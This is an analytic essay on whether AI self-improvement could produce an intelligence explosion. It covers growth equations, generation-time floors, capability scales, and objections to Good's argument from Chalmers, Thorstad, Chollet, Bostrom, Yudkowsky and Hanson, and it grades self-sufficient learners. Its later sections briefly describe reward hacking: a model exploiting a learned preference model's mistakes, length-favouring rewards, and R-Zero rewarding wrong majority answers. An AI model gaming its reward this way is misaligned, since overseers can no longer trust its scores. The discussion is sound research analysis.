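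In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) found that whether growth runs away depends on how much computing power each advance in knowledge adds. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, in which case knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time once computers do the research. He then decided this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec used the square because the speed of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge. In this version, growth would therefore be only exponential if the number of computers stayed constant.

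Now suppose that no doubling in the simplified series can take less than a month. The table shows how much time has passed after each number of doublings.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months passed, no floor | Months passed, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
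| 20 | about 1 million | just under 48 | 61.5 |

The floor doesn't affect the first five doublings. At month 48, when the original series reaches infinity, the computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. After that their speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 a year. This growth is far steeper than Moore's law, but it is still exponential because each trip brings one doubling. If each trip multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would still be super-exponential, and if each trip added a fixed amount, growth would become linear.

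Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that covers only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. Repeating it would probably bring smaller and smaller gains. A new training method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

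The work that AI can't speed up limits how short a generation can get. Suppose a generation takes 12 months, made up of 11 months of work that AI can speed up without limit and one month of physical work that it can't. If AI becomes ten times faster, the generation takes 2.1 months, and if AI becomes 100 times faster, it takes about 1.1 months. However fast AI becomes, the generation still takes at least one month. For this reason, Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

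### What the capability number measures

All these equations need a number for A, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. People could agree on which of two AI systems is more intelligent and still disagree about how much more, and the choice of scale can change an exponential curve into a straight line.

In a Princeton CITP post, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Computers and algorithms had improved exponentially, he wrote, but chess skill had improved only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, much more intelligent machines might be only slightly better at designing their successors, and growth would then be barely faster than linear. His next post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), put the growth of chess programs' Elo ratings at about 50 points a year, roughly a straight line. A player rated 100 points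 above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points in their games.

But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 64% share of the points means a ratio of points won to points lost of 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. A gain of 100 Elo points always multiplies this ratio by 1.8, so a gain of 50 points a year multiplies it by about 1.33. Measured by the ratio, chess programs were improving exponentially, at 33% a year. Felten accepted that the two scales give the same predictions, but defended Elo as more natural because chess officials chose it and use it to divide players into classes of equal width. Ord regards the ratio as more fundamental. Neither argument has much bearing on a runaway, because the loop depends on how quickly a system can improve its successor. Felten's suggestion about machine design could be right, but the straight line in chess is weak evidence for it.

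Changing the scale can also remove super-exponential growth. If A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. But taking a logarithm can't remove an infinity, because if A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does log A. Ord therefore finds that the test for singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the test for super-exponential growth.

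A runaway point is defined by a rising percentage growth rate, so whether growth counts as runaway can depend on the scale used to measure it. The claim is clearest for quantities with natural units, such as the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, and much less clear for an index whose zero point and spacing someone had to choose.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average time a system runs between failures, which engineers often record. Suppose an AI system fails on one task in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. Its average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 1,000. If the system stops failing altogether, that average becomes infinite, but the system's reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord describes this using a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole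 contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's test at any length with perfect reliability. It might still learn slowly from new experience, need far more examples than a person, lack creativity, or use much more computation than a better system would. The horizon measures task length, so a longer one doesn't by itself make the next generation arrive sooner.

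Computing efficiency can mislead in a different way, because it could go to infinity while an AI system was still worse than people at some kinds of thinking. Even with unlimited computing power, the system might do poorly at work that no program can grade, because reinforcement learning would have no reliable reward to train on.

### Ceilings and phases

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. They expect a model that reaches infinity to fit the growth up to a point and then fail. It could still fit most of the change before that point. In the first table, with r at 1.5, A takes 1.9 years to reach 400 and only about another month to reach 40,000. A ceiling a little above 40,000 would make the model badly wrong in the last few days before year two but would hardly affect its fit over the first 1.9 years.

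Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a worse position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. Resources are also limited, since the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their own limits long before these matter. Training data might lack knowledge that people rarely write down. Or the loop might stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a mind close to perfect.

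Chess shows that performance can have a ceiling whatever scale is used to measure it. Felten imagines a player who makes a mistake in 1% of moves, or about one mistake every two games if each side makes 50 moves per game. Against a perfect opponent, this player would draw the games without mistakes and score at least a quarter of the points, so the perfect opponent would be at most about 200 Elo points ahead. Felten cites research that put perfect play at around 3,600, when the best program of 2018 might have been at 3,500. Exponentiating the ratings would have changed the shape of the curve, but the programs would have had no more room to improve.

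Jafari and colleagues translate limits on electrical power, memory and data transfer into a maximum rate of progress. For example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do only a limited amount of computation each second. If such a limit caps the number of units that A can gain per year, A eventually grows linearly. If something caps the percentage growth rate instead, as a minimum generation time can, A eventually grows exponentially.

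Aghion and colleagues add that growth ultimately depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power stations, limited by thermodynamics, became only modestly more efficient. An AI system could get better at thinking without limit and still have a fairly small effect on an economy that needed energy and physical work. Much of this argument concerns output outside the laboratory, and it applies to the improvement loop only as far as AI research itself depends on physical tasks.

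Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe an explosion in four phases, which he numbers from zero.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential at human speed |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls | Super-exponential |
| 2 | AI does all the work and the generation time can fall no further | Exponential at machine speed |
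| 3 | Capability approaches a ceiling | Levels off |

Ord finds this sequence plausible, though it assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor. The growth rate rises only in phase 1, and only because AI is replacing slower human work. This acceleration is temporary even if nothing goes wrong, and progress is fastest after it ends. If AI made research ten times faster and then kept that pace, a laboratory would make a decade of progress each year without any change in the shape of the growth curve. He thinks that could be dangerous enough even without runaway growth.

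### What a few months of rising growth would show

Ord uses growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% to show that rising growth rates are not a sign of singular growth. If a laboratory reported those monthly gains in some measure of capability, many people would read them as the start of a runaway. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year, and faster still in the year after, without ever becoming infinite.

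Growth could continue in many other ways after the same three months. If the rate stays at 30% from the third month on, because AI has taken over all the work it can, A grows about 18-fold in the year. If the rate falls back as the easy improvements run out, A grows by less. Or the generation time might keep shrinking quickly enough for singular growth. The three figures also don't show whether the laboratory bought more chips during those months, or whether the growth would have looked steady on a different scale.

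More generally, Ord argues that the blow-up condition depends on the whole curve, including levels of capability that nobody has reached, because later changes in the growth rate can offset slow or fast growth over any one range. Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic that the condition can be tested. They propose to estimate the exponent from records of computing power, electricity use and benchmark scores, and they prove that an infinity follows if the exponent is above 1. But their proof requires the exponent to stay above 1 as capability rises, which past records can't establish.

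Measurement error makes the problem worse when the exponent is close to 1. With an exponent of 1.01 and the starting values used earlier, A is about 6.8 after 1.9 years, compared with 6.7 for an ordinary exponential. No existing test of AI capability could reliably detect that 2% difference, even though only the first curve becomes infinite, after a century. An exponent of 1.5 would be much easier to recognise, because A would already be 400 after 1.9 years.

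Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent has been rising or falling, and how far and how fast the generation time could still fall. A laboratory can investigate the generation time directly by recording how long each stage of building a new AI system takes and which stages AI can't speed up.

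## Good's argument and the objections to each premise

Good moved from a machine that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. An earlier wording of his, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes, is just as quick. Once somebody had spent, say, $100 million on a machine that was good enough, it could go to work designing a better one. Critics dispute the steps that both versions leave out. With those steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

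- Parity: an AI system can match people at designing AI systems.
- First step: such a system can design one that is better at the job.
- Repetition: the better system can do the same, and so on, without the gains shrinking too fast.
- No outside limit: nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, holds the process back.

Whether parity and the first step are possible at all is mostly a conceptual question about what minds are and whether anything could be a better designer than a human being. Repetition is partly a mathematical question, about how quickly the gains can shrink before the process stalls, and partly a question of measuring how quickly they do shrink. Only measurement can show whether something outside the loop gets in the way, and the answer may change from year to year.

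### Matching people, then beating them

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its best-known philosophical form. He argues that the brain is a kind of machine, so another machine could in principle do what it does, if necessary by simulating it in detail. Engineers can usually extend a method that works, so whatever method produced this machine should eventually produce one more intelligent than any human. Repeating the step would lead to a system as far beyond the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is beyond a mouse.

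In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and directs his objections at the growth that is supposed to follow. But he also remarks that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing, yet were much worse at designing computers. An AI system could likewise beat most people on intelligence tests and still be a poor designer of AI. Parity therefore has to mean parity at designing AI, which laboratories can test.

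Parity with humans also has to be affordable to make a practical difference. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a future in which engineers can build an AI as able as John von Neumann but hardly anyone does. The easy discoveries have already been made, millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only slightly more than one, and human researchers are cheaper.

For the first step, there is plenty of room above the human level, at least in speed. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire about 2 to 200 times a second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that physics should allow minds that think a million times faster than ours and so do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. Engineers may not be able to build such minds, and a fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

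François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, thinks this way of measuring minds is mistaken. In his own summary of his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he writes that intelligence depends on its situation and that the brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence", and that most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains. If he is right, an AI system that designed a brain twice as good as its own might get a designer that was hardly better, because the new brain would have the same books, tools and colleagues.

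Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* had a good answer. Most of those problems come from universes of pure randomness, where nobody could be intelligent. A superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe, where humans and animals are already fairly general reasoners.

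Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. One reply is that brains clearly matter when surroundings are similar. Humans have roughly four times the cortex of a chimpanzee and, as Yudkowsky notes, seem to get much more than four times as much out of it. Chollet could answer that people got most of this advantage from culture, which took thousands of years to build up. But AI systems could have a culture too, with thousands of copies sharing notes, writing tools for one another and dividing up the work, so that their surroundings improved along with the systems themselves.

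Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, come close to this position. They reject the idea of a single vast mind that improves itself, and expect any explosion to involve many AI systems interacting with each other and with people. Chollet's premise therefore counts against an explosion within one isolated system more than against an explosion in general. It leaves open how quickly a society of AI systems could improve the parts of its environment that aren't software, such as laboratories and factories.

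### How fast the gains may shrink

Chalmers bases his claim that the improvement would repeat on what he calls the proportionality thesis. In the wording Yudkowsky quotes, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. So a system 10% more intelligent than its designers can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers lists ways this could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, it might have little to do with skill at design, or a 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after.

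The table shows capability growing from 1 under three patterns of gains. In the middle column, the gain is 10% divided by the round number, and in the last column it halves each round.

| Rounds completed | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%... | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 100 | about 13,800 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | about 2 × 10⁴¹ | 2.10 | 1.21 |

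When the gains halve each round, the process levels off about 21% above the start, however many rounds follow. In the middle column, the gains shrink but still add up without limit, as Ord's boundlessness condition requires. Even so, the first doubling takes about 620 rounds, and a tenfold improvement takes about six billion. So proving that growth has no upper limit would do little to support Good's argument. For the argument to work, the gains must stay large enough to take AI far beyond people in a reasonable number of rounds.

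Even the first column falls short of a runaway. If each round takes a year, capability grows by 10% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and a thousandfold gain takes 73 years. If a designer that is 10% better also works 10% faster, each round takes less time than the last, and the same 73 rounds take just under 11 years. The proportionality thesis therefore needs another premise about how long each generation takes, which neither Good nor most of his critics spell out.

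As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and finds two faults in it. It is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and nobody denies that returns can be high at the start. The difference was also not obviously small, since we might reasonably take the computer as evidence that Turing was a far better designer than most people. It is also doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, which the next round would require. These criticisms seem right, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than show that it is false.

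Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise by treating it as one about returns on investment. A system does mental work, uses some of the results to improve its hardware or methods of thinking, and can then do more mental work. The outcome depends on how much each reinvestment returns. In his pessimistic case, a tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount of performance. For example, if improvement is the base-ten logarithm of work, 1,000 units of work produce 3 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 3 units brings the total work to 1,003, which raises the improvement only to about 3.001. He calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

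He also uses the first nuclear reactor to show why the delay before reinvestment matters. In Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow because the reaction couldn't sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of fission products. With the same multiplication from prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases almost immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. In an AI system, a software improvement resembles a prompt neutron because the system can use it almost at once, while an improvement that needs a new chip factory resembles a late one.

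Yudkowsky's case for high returns draws on human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving the brain doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder. Throughout recorded history, people have also been unable to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, which an AI system could do. He admits that this short version is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolutionary time is also an uncertain guide to engineering, because natural selection and programmers search for improvements in very different ways.

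He was also careful about the rest of the historical record, some of which looks logarithmic, some exponential, and some flat. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 27 years, yet he suspects that many fields make no more progress a year than they used to. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet similarly expects intelligence to grow linearly as civilisation and AI advance, as he thinks science does. Yudkowsky answers that none of these curves is the natural model for AI. Each depends on what people invested and what they got for it, so a good theory should explain all of them together before anyone uses it to predict an explosion.

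### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), separates the effort from the difficulty. Thorstad gives his equation as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines apply, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires optimisation power to rise while recalcitrance stays low. Once the AI system supplies the effort, it is natural to assume that doubling its intelligence doubles optimisation power. Whether an explosion follows then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

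| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| halves | Faster than exponential, reaching infinity by a fixed date |
| stays the same | Exponential |
| rises by a factor of 1.4 | Slower than exponential, though the yearly gain still rises |
| doubles | Linear |

Bostrom chose the top row. He supposed that a roughly constant amount of human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so constant effort implies that each unit takes half as much effort as in the previous doubling. In his model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures hold if people keep up their old effort and the AI system starts by adding an equal amount, which then grows in proportion to its intelligence.

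Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible but modest. For example, a system might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and isn't superintelligent. Others, such as the idea that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, restate the hope without adding evidence. Thorstad thinks the last group misreads history, because the effort behind faster chips was never constant and faster chips didn't make computers proportionally more intelligent. Both corrections are fair, but the figures for chips show that one weakens Bostrom's model much more than the other.

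### Harder ideas against more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one, though stricter approval rules probably explain part of the drop. The best-known study of this pattern, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). At that rate, a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress at the same pace.

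Thorstad cites the study's figures for the chip industry, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He reports that the industry kept Moore's law going over that period because companies put in far more people and money. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, since good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. He concedes that AI would be better at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, and that trouble keeping up is one reason human researchers' productivity has fallen.

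Defenders can accept all of this, because more AI workers may offset harder problems. At one doubling of chip density every two years, the industry achieved about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. If AI systems running on the chips did the research, and each doubling of chip density also doubled the number of researchers, twice as many researchers would be available for only 15% more work. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 8.

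Yudkowsky makes this argument in general terms. He says that if the work got harder quickly enough to stop AI researchers who speed up with their chips, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress, but they did. It would be an odd coincidence if the work suddenly became much harder just as AI took over.

The same figures show that only one of Thorstad's corrections to Bostrom seriously weakens Bostrom's model. The effort needed for each *doubling* of the number of transistors rose eighteenfold, but each doubling added far more transistors than the last, so the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. Bostrom uses "recalcitrance" to mean the effort per added unit. If the unit is a transistor, correcting his assumption of constant effort slows the explosion somewhat but doesn't prevent it. The model fails only if intelligence rises much more slowly than the number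 of transistors.

Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If AI researchers improve with computing power in the same way, each doubling of that power adds only a little skill, and the self-improvement loop soon slows down.

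Some of this depends on the choice of scale, since Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic. Better methods can also achieve gains that more hardware can't. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 when running at 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the available game points. The strongest reply is that a laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its existing AI researcher, without having to build one that is twice as clever.

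*Rebooting the Singularity*, a direct reply to Thorstad and other critics by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, assumes that research effort rises roughly in line with computing power. A central disagreement in the debate over the paper is whether running more copies of an AI system increases research effort proportionally. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that five copies of ChatGPT don't produce ideas that are five times as good, and that identical copies lack the different training and backgrounds that human colleagues bring.

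The co-author answered with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. A company that hires more engineers draws on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits tend to be worse. Copies of Ava would all be as good as she is, and they could retrain and pursue different ideas. The commenter agreed that a few copies would add output roughly in proportion, but predicted that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" because they would all have the same blind spots. Both descriptions are plausible. A laboratory could test them by giving the same research programme to ten copies and then to a thousand, and comparing the results.

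Economic models of the loop, such as those based on Jones's, already allow for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle to an explosion, and finds that one occurs if and only if a single number, r\*, is greater than 1. Each 1% added to the total research done so far changes the technology's growth rate by (r\* − 1)%. Thorstad doesn't claim that the growing difficulty of finding ideas is decisive, and only asks for good evidence that something outweighs it. Estimates of r\* for AI research could supply that evidence, though they are still very uncertain.

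### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if more AI workers outpace the growing difficulty, tasks that AI can't speed up would still limit how short a generation could get. In Thorstad's example, borrowed from Aghion and colleagues, speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. He thinks some such bottleneck is likely, because making better hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity. *Making AI Inevitable* adds that a bottleneck in one sector slows the sectors that depend on it, and that the research needed to clear it is getting more expensive.

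This limit rises as the share of unautomated work shrinks. If AI takes over half of the remaining tenth, the limit rises from ten times to twenty, and with only 1% left it is a hundred times. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the long-run outcome depends on whichever is slower, the growth in effective compute or the rate at which the tasks that only people can do disappear. A bottleneck can therefore hold research back for years without stopping an explosion, provided it keeps easing quickly enough.

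Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of several research sectors in which advances in one help the others. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. This answers Thorstad's objection, but it gives weaker support for a runaway point, because part of the model's feedback comes from higher output funding more research, which is a growing input from outside the loop.

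Thorstad also points to limits in physics. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes chips overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth must stop somewhere, but an intelligence explosion needs only a long run of growth, not an endless one. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, or seven to ten doublings. The increase in transistors that he cites was about 25 doublings, so at least one technology doubled many more times than that before nearing its physical limits. He would reply, reasonably, that doubling transistors is much easier than doubling intelligence.

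Yudkowsky also argues that one obstacle may not be enough, because an intelligent system (or a company that runs one) will look for a way around it, whereas a heap of uranium can't respond to a control rod. If the system can't get more chips, it can work on software, and if experiments are slow, it can choose them more carefully. But this helps only where a substitute exists. Better software can reduce the need for chips but can't eliminate it.

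### One laboratory or the whole economy

Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky for years about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky describes a local explosion, in which one AI system improves its own software, acquires more computers and outpaces the rest of the world. Hanson expects the gains to spread across the economy. Yudkowsky summarises the case for Hanson's view, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the summary is fair. On this account, the world already contains billions of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and neither would an AI system as able as a person.

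Suppose the field finds and publishes 100 useful improvements a month, two of which come from one laboratory. If AI doubles that laboratory's output, the total rises to 102, and its rivals can use the two extra improvements as well. To get far ahead, the laboratory would have to find far more improvements than everyone else combined, or keep its own discoveries secret while still using its rivals' discoveries. Hanson thinks AI would gradually take over more of the work and growth would speed up everywhere.

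Yudkowsky replies that the old growth rate comes from a period when nobody could reinvest in better brains. The two men also disagree about method. Hanson relies on the outside view, predicting from what happened in similar cases. When psychologists ask people when they will finish their Christmas shopping, for example, last year's finish date is a better guide than their plans. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down once the conditions behind them change.

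Hanson's method has a good record where similar cases exist. But it is hard to say which cases are similar to AI that improves AI, and Yudkowsky calls arguing over the choice "reference class tennis". Comparing it with the invention of farming suggests new, faster exponential growth, while comparing it with the origin of human intelligence suggests a much more abrupt change.

Where the growth happens matters a great deal for who would end up with power, but much less for whether there is a runaway point. Either one secretive laboratory or a hundred companies trading improvements could pass that point. Hanson's position counts against a runaway for a different reason. He expects growth to settle at a new steady rate once AI has taken over.

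### How much evidence the argument needs

Thorstad's most general objection is that an explosion is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that starts with a low probability, so a few suggestive considerations aren't enough to support it. Rapid growth in the past is weak evidence, because such growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 extended the faster-than-exponential growth of the world's population and arrived at an infinite number of people in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

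Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. In the version that Thorstad attacks, AI systems become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a strong version from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety.

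This retreat is reasonable, but the weak version is not enough to defend Good's argument. It could be true even if the growth rate rose only while AI was replacing human labour, and Good's chain of ever better designers then stopped after a few generations.

In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012) maintains that there will be superintelligent systems within centuries unless specific conditions prevent it. Allowing much more time makes his claim easier to defend, because even modest gains are enough over several centuries. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, with no acceleration. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore be true even if there is never a runaway point.

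## What a self-sufficient learner would have to supply for itself

AlphaZero learned chess and Go without studying human games, but people gave it the rules, wrote its learning program and paid for its chips. Whether that makes it self-sufficient depends on which of these inputs count. A learning system needs five things to keep improving:

- Problems to work on, such as a board position or a theorem to prove.
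- Experience to learn from, which may be human text or the results of its own attempts.
- Feedback that separates better attempts from worse ones.
- A method of learning, which turns experience and feedback into a better system.
- Hardware and energy.

A system supplies an input for itself if it makes or gathers that input without people preparing it. A robot that takes its own measurements supplies its own experience, even though the facts come from outside. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) similarly distinguishes a machine that needs little human labour from one whose evidence, targets and evaluators all come from its own outputs. The first kind of machine could still run many experiments that prove it wrong.

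The table grades systems by how many of the inputs they supply.

| Grade | The system supplies | Example | People supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A language model learning from human text | All five inputs |
| 1 | Experience | A model learning from its own attempts at set problems | Problems, feedback, method, hardware |
| 2 | Experience and problems | AlphaZero | Feedback (the rules), method, hardware |
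| 3 | Experience, problems and feedback | R-Zero, a language model that sets and marks its own questions | Method, hardware |
| 4 | Everything except hardware | Hypothetical | Hardware |
| 5 | Everything | Biological evolution, roughly | Nothing |

A system can reach one grade without reaching the next. The model that wrote sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 made its own experience but did not choose the next problem. AlphaZero's games produced new positions for it to solve, but it couldn't change what counted as a win. R-Zero, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, does mark its own work, but engineers wrote its training method. A grade 4 system could redesign its own training but would still depend on people for electricity.

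An AI system could begin supplying these inputs in a different order, for example by designing chips while people still chose all its problems. A high grade doesn't guarantee quality. R-Zero answers each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If nine of its sixteen answers to 17 × 24 were 406 and five were 408, it would reward 406, although the correct answer is 408. The part of R-Zero that writes questions gets the highest reward when about half the answers agree, so it tends to write questions on which the majority is fairly likely to be wrong.

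*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning in AI as "outsourced" to human experts. For most current models, engineers collect and clean the data for each stage of training, choose what to reward and decide when to move on to the next stage. A toddler with a new toy makes similar decisions herself when she chooses whether to poke at it, copy another child, follow instructions or stop and imagine what it might do. The paper offers a rough roadmap for a controller, "System M", that would switch between learning by watching and learning by acting, but it doesn't report a working system.

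### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asked how far a learner could get if nothing more came in from outside after people had set it up. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), an agent learns inside a closed system while an observer outside measures its performance. The observer's verdict can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute inside it, such as a reward function. Schaul gives three conditions for the agent to keep improving:

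- Feedback: the substitute must contain enough information to learn from, and must stay in line with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent's experience must remain broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent needs enough memory and computation.

The feedback condition is hard to meet because an agent that uses feedback to correct its behaviour has no way to correct errors in the feedback itself. Suppose a reward meant for clear explanations happens to favour long ones. The explanations get longer and the score keeps rising, but nothing inside the system reveals the mistake.

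Coverage can fail even when the feedback is perfect. A Go program that only played one opening would get an accurate result for every game but wouldn't learn how to handle the other openings. The agent therefore has to keep exploring as it improves.

Schaul describes the conditions as necessary, and he adds in the abstract that an agent that meets them can master any capability. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because the conditions require "sufficiently" informative feedback and "broad enough" coverage without specifying how much is enough. The conditions are more useful for finding where a particular system will fail.

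Schaul argues that language models fall short on feedback, because none of the usual training signals would work in a closed system. Next-word prediction ties a model to real text, but a model can predict well without being useful, and the signal is limited to the text available. Human preferences reflect what the observer wants, but they have to come from outside the system. Developers can close the system by training a second model to imitate those preferences, but the first model can then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

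Schaul proposes having the agent play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. It is easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game than for good thinking in general. Something still has to choose the games, but Schaul thinks this choice is more forgiving, since the system can play a game for a while and then judge whether it helped. He admits that an agent that invented its own games would have no well-defined feedback at this higher level, so the proposal reduces the problem without eliminating it. Every agent also has some things it can't change, if only its basic computing operations and the laws of physics, so even grade 4 is a matter of degree.

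### The information objection

A more basic objection is that a closed system can't learn anything about the world, however good its feedback. Zenil and colleagues rely on a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is a fact about the world, Y is the data a system has about it, and Z is anything the system computes from Y alone. I(X; Y) measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the fact. By the theorem, Z can't reduce that uncertainty any further than Y did.

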